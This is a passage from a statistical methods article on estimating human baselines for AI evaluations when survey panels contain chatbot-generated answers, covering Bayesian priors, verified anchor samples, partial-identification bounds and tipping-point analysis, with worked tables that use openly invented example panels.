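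Including some items on which the model is stricter than people and some on which it is more permissive helps distinguish copied model answers from indiscriminate agreement. Copied answers lower acceptance on the first kind of item and raise it on the second, while respondents who agree with everything raise it on both.

The answers alone can be used to estimate only how contaminated the panels are relative to each other. In the six-panel example, panel 4's gap is 71% of panel 1's. If panel 1 were clean, panel 4 would have a contaminated share of 29% and *h* would be 40.8%. If panel 1 had a share of 20%, panel 4's would be 43% and *h* would be 31%. Both possibilities fit the acceptance rates perfectly, and no number of additional items would rule out either one. Estimating the overall level of contamination requires the flag rates or a verified panel, whose members are known to have answered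 unaided.

Estimating ε from the answers also brings back the risk of mistaking genuine agreement with the model for contamination. One safeguard is to run the analysis twice, first estimating ε from the flags alone and then from both the flags and the answers. If the second run gives a panel a much higher ε, either the tests missed contamination or the panel's members really do agree with the model more. The evaluator should then report the baseline from the first run as the main result, with the second run's baseline beside it.

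The model can also let the contaminated share vary between items by giving each item its own small deviation from the panel's ε on the log-odds scale. Items that require reading a long scenario should probably have a separate average.

### What a wrong prior does

A wrong prior for *m* does more harm when the panels provide less information about *m*. The table shows the estimated human rate in three pools when the prior for *m* is centred on 80%, 50% or 20%. In each pool, the true human rate is 40%, and 80% of contaminated answers accept the action. The calculations use a σ of 10 points and a τ of 3 points.

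| Contaminated shares of the six panels | Plain average | Prior at 80% (correct) | Prior at 50% | Prior at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 60%, as in the six-panel example | 49.8% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| 3% to 10% | 42.4% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 43.7% |
| 24.5% in every panel | 49.8% | 40.0% | 49.7% | 59.5% |

In the six-panel example, acceptance rises so clearly with the flag rate that even a prior with the wrong direction gives a better result than the plain average. The mistake is also visible because the estimate of *m* moves from 20% to about 65%, a shift of more than four prior standard deviations. In the last pool, the panels are all alike and contain no information about *m*, so the prior alone determines the correction, and a prior with the wrong direction roughly doubles the error.

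A more likely mistake is to assume that contaminated answers come from chatbots when they are mostly random clicks. Suppose only 50% of contaminated answers accept the action in the last pool, so every panel shows about 42.5%. A prior centred on 80% for those answers would lower the estimate of human acceptance to 30.3%. The estimated gap between people and a model that accepts the action 80% of the time would then be about 50 points. The true gap is 40 points, and the uncorrected gap is about 38. A strong prior taken from the tested model can therefore exaggerate how much the model differs from people.

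### Sets of priors and a beta posterior with a direction

An evaluator who can't defend a single prior can use robust Bayesian analysis, which takes a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest results. *A Robust Bayesian Bias-Adjusted Random Effects Model* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to four trials of the arthritis drug rituximab. The model without bias adjustment gave an average effect of 1.47 on the log-odds scale. When each trial's quality weight could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.95, the average effect ranged from 1.33 to 1.65.

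Their biases are centred on zero, so the set changes only how much each trial counts. For contaminated panels, the set should contain priors for *m* with different centres. If the centres run from 50% to 80%, the estimates in the table range from 40.0% to 41.6% for the six-panel example and from 40.0% to 49.7% for the pool of identical panels. The second range is wider because those panels can't correct the prior. The set should exclude priors with implausible centres, since even one can make the range too wide to be useful.

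For a single yes/no item in one panel, O'Neill (2025), in *The Pushed Beta Distribution and Contaminated Binary Sampling*, derives an exact posterior that includes a direction. One version of the model fits a panel in which every contaminated answer is a yes and ε is known. If *a* people say yes, *r* say no, and all values of *h* are equally likely beforehand, the posterior density is proportional to

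(1 − *h*)^*r* × [ε + (1 − ε)*h*]^*a*

The usual beta posterior has *h*^*a* as its second factor. Adding ε inside the brackets shifts the distribution toward lower values of *h*, because contamination explains some of the yes answers. If 260 of 500 respondents say yes and ε is 20%, the most probable human rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 34.5% to 45.5%. If only 90 said yes, the contamination equation would give an impossible human rate of −2.5%, while the posterior would stay above zero.

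If a chatbot says yes only 80% of the time, the probability of a yes is (1 − ε)*h* + ε*m*, with *m* = 0.8. The evaluator can then compute the posterior on a grid of values for *h*. O'Neill stresses that the contaminated share, ε, has to be known, because otherwise the data cannot identify *h*. In practice an evaluator has only an estimate of ε, and should average the posterior over plausible values of ε so that the interval for *h* isn't too narrow.

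## Using a verified human sample as an anchor

Directional bias models rely on a prior for what contaminated answers look like. A verified panel replaces some of that guesswork with data. Even a few hundred people known to be answering unaided give a rough estimate of the human answer, which the evaluator can use as an anchor to measure how far off the cheaper panels are.

### What can serve as an anchor

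Supervised in-person sessions give the best protection against LLM answers, because someone in the room can see whether a participant consults a chatbot. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* and Celebi and colleagues both used in-person groups for comparison. These sessions are slow and expensive, and participants tend to be students or other people who live nearby. People may also give more socially acceptable answers when someone is watching, and they can still be inattentive under supervision.

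A probability panel recruited by address covers the population better. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents, Courtney Kennedy, who leads the center's work on methods, acknowledges that panel members could use AI but argues that they have little to gain. Each has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns $11 per survey on average, or about $22 a month. She estimates that someone running five AI accounts on open-enrolment surveys could make $30,000. Checks for inattention support her argument. For *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Epoch AI asked 2,015 members of an address-recruited panel which AI services they used. The list included a fictitious service, which nobody selected. When Mercer listed an invented social media platform in an open-enrolment survey, 6% of respondents claimed to use it.

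The weakness of these panels is that few of the people invited take part. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a survey of 5,119 adults. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that such a small minority is unlikely to resemble everyone else. They point out that all 81 probability-based polls in an analysis of the 2020 US presidential race overestimated Joe Biden's vote share. Their employer, Verasight, sells both kinds of sample. In their analysis of 2024 polls, the probability samples were slightly more accurate until Enns and Marshall restricted the comparison to more transparent firms. They also note that nobody seems to have measured LLM fraud in probability surveys.

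Verifying respondents' identities is not enough to make a sample a reliable anchor. Mercer asked respondents in an open-enrolment sample for their names and addresses and matched these to a national voter file. Among those who matched, 12% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, compared with 7% of the whole sample. Many careful respondents had declined to give their details, and some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's.

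Answers collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain almost no LLM text, and they are free if another study has already asked the question. But open-enrolment samples already contained bogus respondents before ChatGPT, as Kennedy and colleagues found. Opinions also change. Someone who answered a question about AI and criminal sentencing in 2021, for example, had never used ChatGPT. Old data are therefore a better anchor for everyday moral judgements than for attitudes to AI.

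Errors in the anchor pass into the baseline. If 2% of its answers came from a chatbot that accepts an action 80% of the time, a human rate of 40% would appear as 40.8%. A difference in population can cause a larger error. If students accept the action 45% of the time and the public 40%, a student anchor would make a clean panel of the public look five points too low. One remedy is to invite a random subset of the online panel to supervised video sessions, although those who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

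### The power prior

The simplest way to combine an anchor with cheap panels is to count each panel answer as a fraction of a verified one. Ibrahim and Chen introduced the power prior in 2000 for reusing data from earlier studies. It raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. If *V* stands for the verified answers, *P* for the panel answers and π₀ for the prior before any data, the posterior for the human rate *h* is proportional to

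*L*(*h* | *V*) × *L*(*h* | *P*)^*a* × π₀(*h*)

The panels have no influence when *a* = 0, and their answers count in full when *a* = 1. For values in between, *N* panel respondents count as about *aN* verified ones, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026). *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) applies the method to body mass index so that neither sample dominates the other.

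Suppose 400 verified people accept the action at the true rate of 40%, and the evaluator adds the 3,000 respondents of the six-panel example, who accept it 49.8% of the time. With a flat prior, the estimate is

(400 × 40% + *a* × 3,000 × 49.8%) / (400 + 3,000*a*)

The root mean squared error (RMSE) in the table combines the bias with sampling error.

| Weight (*a*) | Panel respondents count as | Estimate | RMSE |
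|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 people | 40.0% | 2.4 points |
| 0.01 | 30 people | 40.7% | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 300 people | 44.2% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 3,000 people | 48.6% | 8.7 points |

Even a weight of 0.1 gives the panels 43% of the influence because they are large. The resulting 95% interval, from 40.5% to 47.9%, excludes the true value.

The weight has to shrink as the panels grow. If *B* is the likely size of the panels' bias and σ² the variance of a single answer (about 0.25 for a yes/no item), the expected squared error is smallest when

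*a* = 1 / (1 + *NB*²/σ²)

For the six panels, with a bias of 9.8 points, this gives 0.009. The formula also implies that the panels, however large they are, are never worth more than σ²/*B*² verified people, which is 26 here. With a bias of 2 points, the limit would be 625. *ANPP* (2024) describes a related result from 2006 that connects the weight to the variance in a hierarchical model.

*From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a separate weight for each data set. If the evaluator knew each panel's bias, the formula would give panel 1 a weight of 0.88 and panel 6 a weight of 0.008. The estimate would be 41.4%, with an RMSE of 1.9 points. But an evaluator who knew the biases that well should subtract them instead.

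An analyst can also put a prior on *a* and estimate *a* from the data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a common class of regression models, the estimated weight converges to zero if the two data sets differ at all. This takes a lot of data. With 400 verified people and a uniform prior on *a*, the estimate in the example is still about 43%.

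Chen and colleagues suggest first selecting the borrowed respondents whose backgrounds most resemble those in the anchor sample. This reduces population differences, but a bot can claim any background. Mercer's checks flagged unusually many people who said they were young or Hispanic, and he thinks many of those claims were false. Matching to an anchor sample of young people could therefore select more bogus respondents.

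### Priors that respond to disagreement

A commensurate prior assumes that the anchor's true rate differs from the panels' by a normally distributed amount, whose typical size is estimated. Chen and colleagues favour a prior with two parts, one for close agreement and one for little agreement. For a rate near 40%, their settings on the log-odds scale correspond to typical differences of under two points for the first part and 14 points or more for the second. If both parts start out equally likely, the 9.8-point gap in the example reduces the probability of close agreement from 50% to about 7%. The estimate is then only about half a point too high.

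The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior fits a random-effects model to the panels and uses it to predict the true rate in one more sample, the anchor. If the panels disagree with one another, the prediction is vague and has little influence. Schmidli and colleagues made this prior robust in 2014 by mixing it with a vague one:

prior = γ × MAP prior + (1 − γ) × vague prior

The anchor's answers then update γ to

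γ′ = γ*Z*₁ / [γ*Z*₁ + (1 − γ)*Z*₂]

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the probabilities of those answers under the MAP prior and the vague prior. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague prior as a 20% chance that the old and new data conflict. The table uses that weight, the same 400 verified people and three pools of 3,000 respondents, and treats the between-panel standard deviation τ as known.

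| Contaminated shares of the six panels | Panel average | MAP prior | Robust MAP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 60%, as in the six-panel example | 49.8% | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| 24.5% in every panel | 49.8% | 48.6% | 40.4% |
| 10% in every panel | 44.0% | 43.5% | 43.3% |

The robust version is most useful when all the panels agree on a badly wrong value, as in the middle row. It hardly helps against the 4-point bias in the last row, because a sample of 400 verified people is too small to reliably distinguish that bias from sampling error. The same problem affects methods that first test whether two samples are compatible, such as the one in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023). A 5% significance test would detect the 4-point bias only about a third of the time.

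### Carrying the correction over to other items

Alternatively, the evaluator can measure the panels' bias on items that the anchor also answered and use it to correct the remaining items. Simply subtracting the average bias, however, can make an estimate much less accurate. Suppose the six panels average 9.8 points too high on items that people accept 40% of the time and the model accepts 80% of the time. On a new item that people also accept 40% of the time but the model accepts only 20% of the time, the panels would average 35.1%. Subtracting 9.8 points would lower the estimate to 25.3%, further from the correct 40%.

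It is safer to carry over the contaminated share. If contaminated answers match the tested model's, the bias on each item is ε(*t* − *h*), where *t* is the model's answer. The evaluator estimates ε by regressing the panels' bias on the gap between the model and the anchor. For an item that the anchor did not answer, the estimate is then

*h* = (*y* − ε*t*) / (1 − ε)

where *y* is the panels' average. With ε = 24.5%, this gives the correct 40% for the new item. If many contaminated answers are random clicks, the regression can include a second term for the distance between people's answer and the one that random clicking would produce.

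Suppose 400 verified people answer 20 items on which the model differs from people by 20 points. If the items are independent, the estimate of ε has a standard error of about 2.3 points. On a new item with a 40-point gap, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for asking the 400 people directly. The 1.7-point figure holds only if ε and the kind of contaminated answer are the same for the new item as for the original 20.

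The evaluator can test that assumption by leaving out each anchored item in turn, predicting its human rate from the others, and comparing the prediction with the rate measured in the anchor sample. In the example, sampling error alone would produce a typical discrepancy of 2.8 points. If the actual discrepancies have a root mean square of 4 points, the bias varies between items by about √(4² − 2.8²) = 2.9 points beyond what the correction predicts. Including this variation raises the standard error for the new item from 1.7 to 3.3 points.

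Mercer's trap questions provide a small real example, because the true answer to each was almost certainly no. In the same sample of 11,114 people, 6% said they used the invented platform, 9% that they had received payments from an agency abolished in 1920, 10% that they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% that they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Predicting each figure from the average of the other three gives errors of up to 3 points, while sampling error is about a quarter of a point. The bias on one question is therefore only a rough guide to the bias on another, even when the questions are similar.

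A result on the anchored items probably carries over less well to items unlike them. According to Pew's Q&A, open-enrolment polls can measure presidential approval among all adults about as well as probability polls, but give wrong results for young adults and for rare traits such as belief in conspiracy theories. The evaluator should therefore choose the anchored items at random from the full set, with some from each topic and format. Otherwise the test provides little information about the other items.

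### A precedent from meta-analysis

*Measurement Error in Meta-Analysis (MEMA)* (Campbell, de Jong and colleagues, 2020) uses unbiased studies as an anchor in much the same way. Random error in a predictor multiplies the slope of a regression line by a factor between 0 and 1, just as copied model answers multiply the gap between a panel and the model by 1 − ε. The paper's statistical model fixes this factor at 1 for studies known to be free of this error and estimates it for the others.

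They tested the model on 13 schools in which reading scores predicted science scores with a slope of about 0.57. After they added noise to the reading scores of eight schools, the ordinary pooled slope fell to 0.34. When they specified in the model which five schools were clean, it estimated 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.68. The five clean schools alone gave 0.55, with a wider interval from 0.41 to 0.73, so the noisy data still added information.

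Without that information, the estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, depending on the model version and the prior. The correction can only make a slope steeper, so it can also bias estimates from clean data. When no school had added noise and the model wasn't told that any were clean, its simplest version gave 0.81. Campbell and colleagues also stress that the model attributes every systematic difference between clean and biased studies to measurement error. An evaluator who uses students as the anchor for online panels would therefore mistake differences between students and online workers for contamination.

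### Splitting a budget

Cheap respondents reduce sampling error but not the bias that remains after correction. Let *B* now be the typical size of that remaining bias, and let *c*ᵥ and *c*ₚ be the costs of a verified and a panel respondent. If both groups answer the item and the evaluator weights them as in the power-prior formula, the best number of panel respondents is about

*N* = (σ²/*B*²) × (√(*c*ᵥ/*c*ₚ) − 1)

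The rest of the budget goes to verified people. At this point, another dollar improves the estimate equally in either group.

Suppose the budget is $20,000, a verified respondent costs $40 and a panel respondent costs $4 (invented prices). For the new item above, uncertainty about ε and variation between items leave a *B* of about 3 points. With σ² = 0.24, the rule gives 267 × 2.16 = 577 panel respondents for about $2,300, which leaves enough for 442 verified respondents. The combined sample is about as accurate as 625 verified respondents. The whole budget would buy 500 verified respondents, or 5,000 panel respondents who together are only as accurate as about 250 verified ones. Dividing by 1 − ε also magnifies sampling error. Allowing for this raises the best number of panel respondents to about 650 and lowers the combined sample's equivalent to about 590 verified respondents.

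Without correction, *B* would be 9.8 points and the rule would allocate only 54 panel respondents. If *B* were 1 point, the rule would allocate the whole budget to panels, but the evaluator would then have no anchor for checking that the bias is so small. A larger anchor would also reduce *B*, which the rule treats as fixed, so it is sensible to buy somewhat more verified respondents than the rule allocates.

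## Bounds and tipping points for the contamination that remains

Even an anchored correction relies on estimates of the contaminated share ε and the contaminated answers, and either may be wrong. Detection tests cannot rule out hidden contamination. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested an AI agent built by a designer who knew the detection tests, and the agent passed every one it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23, far more than the $1 it would have earned, so such agents are probably rare for now. An evaluator can still calculate how far off the baseline could be and how much contamination it would take to change a conclusion.

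### What one panel allows

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, start from almost no assumptions. Solving the contamination equation for the human rate gives *h* = (*y* − ε*m*)/(1 − ε). Nobody needs to know the contaminated rate *m* to see that it lies between 0 and 1, so

(*y* − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ *h* ≤ *y*/(1 − ε)

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off there. In panel 4 of the six-panel example, 52% accept the action and ε is 30%. If every contaminated answer was a yes, the human rate is 31.4%, and if every one was a no, it is 74.3%. A smaller ε gives a narrower interval inside this one, so the same limits hold if the evaluator knows only that ε is at most 30%. More respondents would reduce the sampling error in the two limits, which is about 3 points for 500 people, but would not bring the limits closer together.

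These limits apply to the people who answered unaided, and to everyone in the panel only if people who used a chatbot hold the same views as the rest. An earlier version of the article, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), also covers the case where their views may differ. The limits are then *y* − ε and *y* + ε, or 22% and 82% for panel 4.

For an average rating, the lower limit is the mean after deleting the highest 30% of answers, and the upper limit is the mean after deleting the lowest 30%. Suppose that on a seven-point scale 20% of answers are 1, 15% are 2, 10% are 3, 10% are 4, 15% are 5, 15% are 6 and 15% are 7. The observed mean is 3.9, and the human mean could be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.0.

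Further assumptions narrow the range, as the table shows for panel 4.

| Assumptions | Possible human rate |
|---|---|
| ε is at most 30% | 31.4–74.3% |
| ε is at most 30%, and contamination can only raise acceptance | 31.4–52.0% |
| ε is between 23% and 37%, and *m* is between 70% and 90% | 29.7–46.6% |
| ε is exactly 30%, and *m* is between 70% and 90% | 35.7–44.3% |

Horowitz and Manski question the purpose of robust point estimates, since the data cannot determine the quantity being estimated. They consider it more natural to estimate bounds on that quantity. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that their bounds on a mean are informative whenever the probability of contamination is below one, and that later work extends them to partly verified data. But the widest bounds allow for the possibility that every contaminated answer was a no. An evaluator who has asked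 several chatbots the question and mostly received yes answers has good reason to use a narrower range for *m*.

Removing flagged respondents also narrows the bounds. Screening panel 4 with the earlier test leaves an acceptance rate of 44.7% and a contaminated share of 11.7%. Without any assumption about *m*, the human rate lies between 37.3% and 50.6%. If the test catches only 40% of contaminated responses instead of 70%, the same flag rate implies that much more contamination remains, and the range widens to 4% to 78%.

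### Combining bounds across panels

*Meta-Analysis for Medical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) combines studies by intersecting their bounds instead of averaging their estimates. If every panel's interval contains the human rate, the rate must lie between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The table applies this to the six panels, setting each panel's ε to the upper limit of its 95% interval from the flag rates.

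| Panel | Upper limit on ε | Human rate, any contaminated answers | Human rate, if contamination only raises acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 37.0–43.4% | 37.0–40.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 35.6–46.7% | 35.6–42.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 34.1–51.8% | 34.1–44.0% |
| 4 | 37% | 23.8–82.5% | 23.8–52.0% |
| 5 | 48% | 15.4–100% | 15.4–56.0% |
| 6 | 70% | 0–100% | 0–64.0% |
| Intersection | | 37.0–43.4% | 37.0–40.8% |

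Panel 1 alone sets both limits of the intersection, and panel 6 does not narrow it. Manski points out that if the bounds are correct, a weighted average outside their intersection must be wrong. The plain average of 49.8% falls outside it, even when panel 1's interval is widened to about 32–48% to allow for sampling error.

Combining panels can also narrow the bounds. Diemer, Zuccolo and Swanson (2022), in *Partial Identification of the Average Causal Effect in Multiple Study Populations*, combined two cohorts to bound the effect of drinking in pregnancy on children's attention problems. Using one genetic variant, they bounded the change in risk between −51 and 43 percentage points in the first cohort and between −11 and 88 in the second. The intersection, −11 to 43, takes one limit from each cohort but doesn't show whether drinking raises the risk.

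An empty intersection means that at least one finding or assumption is wrong. If an evaluator assumes that ε is at most 5% in all six panels, panel 1 allows human rates from 37.7% to 42.9% and panel 6 from 62.1% to 67.4%, so no single rate fits both. The limit on ε may be too low, or unaided people may differ between the platforms. Diemer and colleagues stress that intersecting bounds requires the same true value in every population. If τ is about 3 points, a rough remedy is to widen each interval by 6 points at both ends before intersecting them. Sampling error can also make an intersection too narrow or empty, because the intersection runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

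A nonempty intersection may still exclude the true value. If the evaluator assumes that ε is at most 25% in every panel, which is false for panels 4 to 6, the intersection of the six panels' bounds runs only from 52.0% to 54.4% and excludes the true 40%. The narrow range is a warning sign, because it requires nearly all contaminated answers to be yes in panel 6 and no in panel 1.

If the evaluator believes that at least one panel's bounds are correct but doesn't know which panel's, the human rate could lie anywhere in the union of all the panels' bounds. Diemer and colleagues find it hard to imagine, in many settings, a bias that would affect only one study. Such a bias is easier to imagine for panels, since a new agent could spread on one platform first. Here, however, the union is 0–100%, so it doesn't narrow the range for the human rate.

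### The tipping point of a conclusion

Bounds give the range of human rates that an assumption allows. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, instead fix a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it, an idea they trace to Horowitz and Manski. For a human baseline, the tipping point is the contaminated share, or the shift per panel, at which the stated conclusion changes.

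*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes how to find such a point by setting a bound equal to the critical value and solving for the unknown assumption. If the conclusion changes when the human rate reaches *c*, the contamination equation gives

ε* = (*y* − *c*)/(*m* − *c*)

If the result isn't between 0 and 1, no amount of contamination with that *m* could have moved the rate from *c* to *y*.

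An evaluator might draw two conclusions from the plain average of 49.8%. The first is that people differ from the tested model, which accepts the action 80% of the time. This conclusion fails if *h* is really 80%. The second is that people are within five points of another model, which accepts the action 52% of the time. This conclusion fails if *h* is below 47% or above 57%, and Masten and Poirier's rule for two-sided claims is to use whichever limit is reached first as contamination rises. The table shows the average contaminated share that would overturn each conclusion.

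| Contaminated answers that accept (*m*) | "People differ from the tested model" | "The second model is within five points of people" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 19.5% |
| 50% | No share | 93.3% |
| 80% | No share | 8.5% |
| 100% | No share | 5.3% |

Without any assumption about *m*, the first conclusion holds for contamination up to 37.8%, and the second only up to 5.3%. The true average share is 24.5%, with *m* at 80%. People do differ from the tested model, and the true difference between people and the second model is 12 points.

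Even a small share of contaminated answers can overturn a claim that a model is close to people. A model is within five points of people only if the human rate lies in a window 10 points wide. With a contaminated share of 0.10/1.10 = 9.1%, the human rate could lie outside that window even for the most favourable observed rate, whatever the model's own rate (unless the model's rate is within five points of 0% or 100%). More respondents would not raise this limit, but a narrower range for *m* can. If all contaminated answers came from chatbots that accept the action 52% of the time, as the second model does, the contaminated share would have to reach 56% to overturn that model's apparent closeness.

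Stronger claims of difference also fail at lower levels of contamination. In the worst case, the claim that people are at least 20 points from the tested model fails at 17% contamination, compared with 37.8% for the weaker claim. Clinical trials use similar two-way calculations for missing data. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes plans for the evoke and evoke+ trials to vary several assumptions together and find the combinations that would change the conclusions.

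The tipping point can also be a shift that affects every panel equally. The first conclusion fails if contamination moved all six panels 30.2 points away from the model, and the second fails if it raised them all by 2.8 points. A smaller shift can remove statistical support for a conclusion. In a simulated example in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, the estimated treatment effect reached zero at a shift of 7.2 points, but its confidence interval included zero from 4.7 points. For the six panels, the 95% sampling interval of the plain average stops supporting the first conclusion at 28.4 points and the second at 1.0 point.

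*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) instead calculates how large a bias shared by all studies would have to be to bring the proportion with a large true effect below a chosen level. In the random-effects model of the six panels, about 87% of platforms would have a gap of more than 20 points from the tested model. A shared bias of 10.2 points would reduce that proportion to 50%.

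If a verified panel is available, it can be combined with a larger, biased sample. *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) defines the b-value as the bias, in standard errors of the unbiased estimate, at which the combined result stops being significant. Suppose 40% of 400 verified people and 44% of 3,000 respondents in the larger sample accept the action, while a model accepts it 36% of the time. The verified sample alone is too small to show a difference from the model. The precision-weighted average of both samples is 43.5%, and its difference from the model remains significant unless the larger sample's bias could be about 7 points or more, which corresponds to a b-value of 2.8. Lin and colleagues recommend a different combined estimate, based on soft thresholding, because a large bias can badly distort the precision-weighted one.

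### Bias-aware meta-analysis

Zou and Ding turn this reasoning into a pooling method for many studies. Each panel has its own fixed, unknown bias, and the biases need not average out to zero. The evaluator only assumes that none is larger than a stated limit, in either direction:

|bias of panel *j*| ≤ *b* × √*J* × SE

Here *J* is the number of panels and SE is the standard error of the inverse-variance estimate, which meta-analysts call the fixed-effect estimate. With six panels and an SE of 0.9 points, *b* = 1 allows each panel a bias of √6 × 0.9 = 2.2 points, about the standard error of a single panel.

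The method keeps the fixed-effect estimate and widens its interval to

estimate ± SE × *L*

where *L* is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean √*J* × *b* and standard deviation 1. Statisticians call this a folded-normal distribution. With *b* = 0, *L* is the usual 1.96. The interval has to cover the worst case, in which every panel errs by the full limit in the same direction. For large biases, its half-width is therefore close to the limit itself plus 1.64 standard errors. If each panel may be off by 10 points, the interval around 49.9% runs from 38.4% to 61.4%. Unlike the random-effects interval, it contains the true 40%.

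Zou and Ding recommend reporting two values of *b*. The minimum bias for compatibility is the smallest *b* that the scatter between panels does not rule out, according to a test based on Cochran's *Q*. The maximum bias for significance is the value at which the interval first includes the null value, in this case the tested model's 80%. With many studies, they are approximately

minimum ≈ τ/(√*J* × SE)

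maximum ≈ |estimate − null value|/(√*J* × SE)

For the six panels, the minimum is 9.0/2.2 = 4.1 and the maximum is 30.1/2.2 = 13.7. The largest panel bias must be at least 9 points to explain the scatter, and biases would have to be about 30 points to explain away the difference from the model. These approximations are rough with so few panels, and the exact values are about 3.1 and 13.0. In Zou and Ding's own analysis of eight trials of psychedelic therapy, the approximate minimum was 1.11 and the exact minimum was 0.27.

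If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of bias both fits the data and supports the conclusion. This is the case for the claim that the second model is within five points of people. The interval stays between 47% and 57% only if no panel's bias exceeds about 1.4 points, which is well below the minimum.

The evaluator must also judge how large the biases could plausibly be. Zou and Ding suggest comparing each panel with the pooled estimate, but note that these differences cannot reveal a bias shared by all studies. Panel 6 is 14 points above the pooled estimate and 24 points above the truth. If all six panels were equally contaminated, both the differences and the minimum bias that fits the data would be close to zero. For the same reason, the narrowest interval that fits the data can miss the truth. At the exact minimum bias for these panels, that interval runs from 41.7% to 58.2%. Zou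 and Ding warn that it need not have its nominal coverage.

The contamination equation gives a better guide. If contaminated and human answers differ by 40 points, panel 6 has the largest bias, 24 points, or *b* = 10.9. This bias is below the maximum, so the difference between people and the tested model remains.

This method's symmetric limit allows downward biases as large as upward ones. An evaluator who is confident that contamination only raises acceptance can instead assume that each bias lies between zero and *B*. The interval then runs from the estimate minus *B* to the estimate, widened by about 1.64 standard errors at each end. With *B* = 24 points, it runs from 24.4% to 51.4%, whereas the symmetric interval runs from 24.4% to 75.4%. Upward bias of any size could not explain a finding that people accept the action less often than the tested model, but it could explain a finding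 that they accept it more often than a stricter model.

A one-sided limit also doubles the bias that must be allowed for the panels to be compatible, from about 9 points to 18. Compatibility depends only on how far the panels' biases differ from each other, and biases between −9 and +9 points can differ by up to 18 points, as can biases between 0 and 18. With the one-sided limit, the narrowest interval that fits the data includes the true 40%.

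Each panel could also have its own limit, although this goes beyond Zou and Ding's method. With the upper limits on ε from the earlier table and a difference of 40 points, the weighted average of the six limits is 12.5 points, which gives a one-sided interval of 35.9% to 51.4%.

### What to report

A contamination rate means little without a description of how it was measured. Rothschild and colleagues criticise a published rate because its authors did not provide the survey instrument, sampling protocol or analysis pipeline, and apparently had not applied the usual quality controls first. The choice of tests alone can change the rate considerably. On CloudResearch's Connect platform, the seven-platform study flagged 5.4% of respondents with its most effective test and 10.8% with all five effective ones. The report should therefore name each test, give its sensitivity and false-positive rate,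 and state whether the flag rates apply before or after other exclusions. It should also give dates, because both agents and platforms change. For example, MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

The tables below show a report for the six-panel example, with invented sources and dates. Each panel has 500 respondents, and the flag rates apply before any exclusions. The ranges for ε are 95% intervals calculated from the flag rates. If an evaluator has only a prior range for the platform, the report should say so.

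| Panel | Source | Date | Flag rate | ε (range) | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability-based panel | May 2026 | 4.3% | 2% (0–6%) | 40.8% |
| 2 | Direct panel A | May 2026 | 6.4% | 5% (0–10%) | 42.0% |
| 3 | Direct panel B | June 2026 | 9.7% | 10% (5–15%) | 44.0% |
| 4 | Marketplace A | June 2026 | 23.1% | 30% (23–37%) | 52.0% |
| 5 | Marketplace B | June 2026 | 29.8% | 40% (32–48%) | 56.0% |
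| 6 | MTurk, unscreened | June 2026 | 43.2% | 60% (50–70%) | 64.0% |

The second table gives the pooled result under each method.

| Method | Human rate | 95% interval or bounds | Gap to tested model (80%) | Gap to second model (52%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.8% | 48.0–51.6% | 30.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Random-effects mean | 49.8% | 42–57% | 30.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Average without flagged respondents | 44.4% | 42.4–46.4% | 35.6 points | 7.6 points |
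| Same, also without panels 4 to 6 | 40.7% | 38.1–43.3% | 39.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Regression on ε, with τ of 3 points | 40.0% | 33.5–46.5% | 40.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Intersection of worst-case bounds | None | 37.0–43.4% | 36.6–43.0 points | 8.6–15.0 points |
| Bias-aware, upward bias of up to 24 points | 49.9% | 24.4–51.4% | 28.6–55.6 points | 0.6–27.6 points |

Only the two methods that ignore contamination put the second model within five points of people, and the bias-aware interval is inconclusive. The last table compares each conclusion's tipping point with the estimated contamination in the plain average.

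| Conclusion from the plain average | Tipping share, any contaminated answers | Tipping share, if 80% of contaminated answers accept | Estimated average ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| People differ from the tested model | 37.8% | None | 24.5% |
| The second model is within five points of people | 5.3% | 8.5% | 24.5% |
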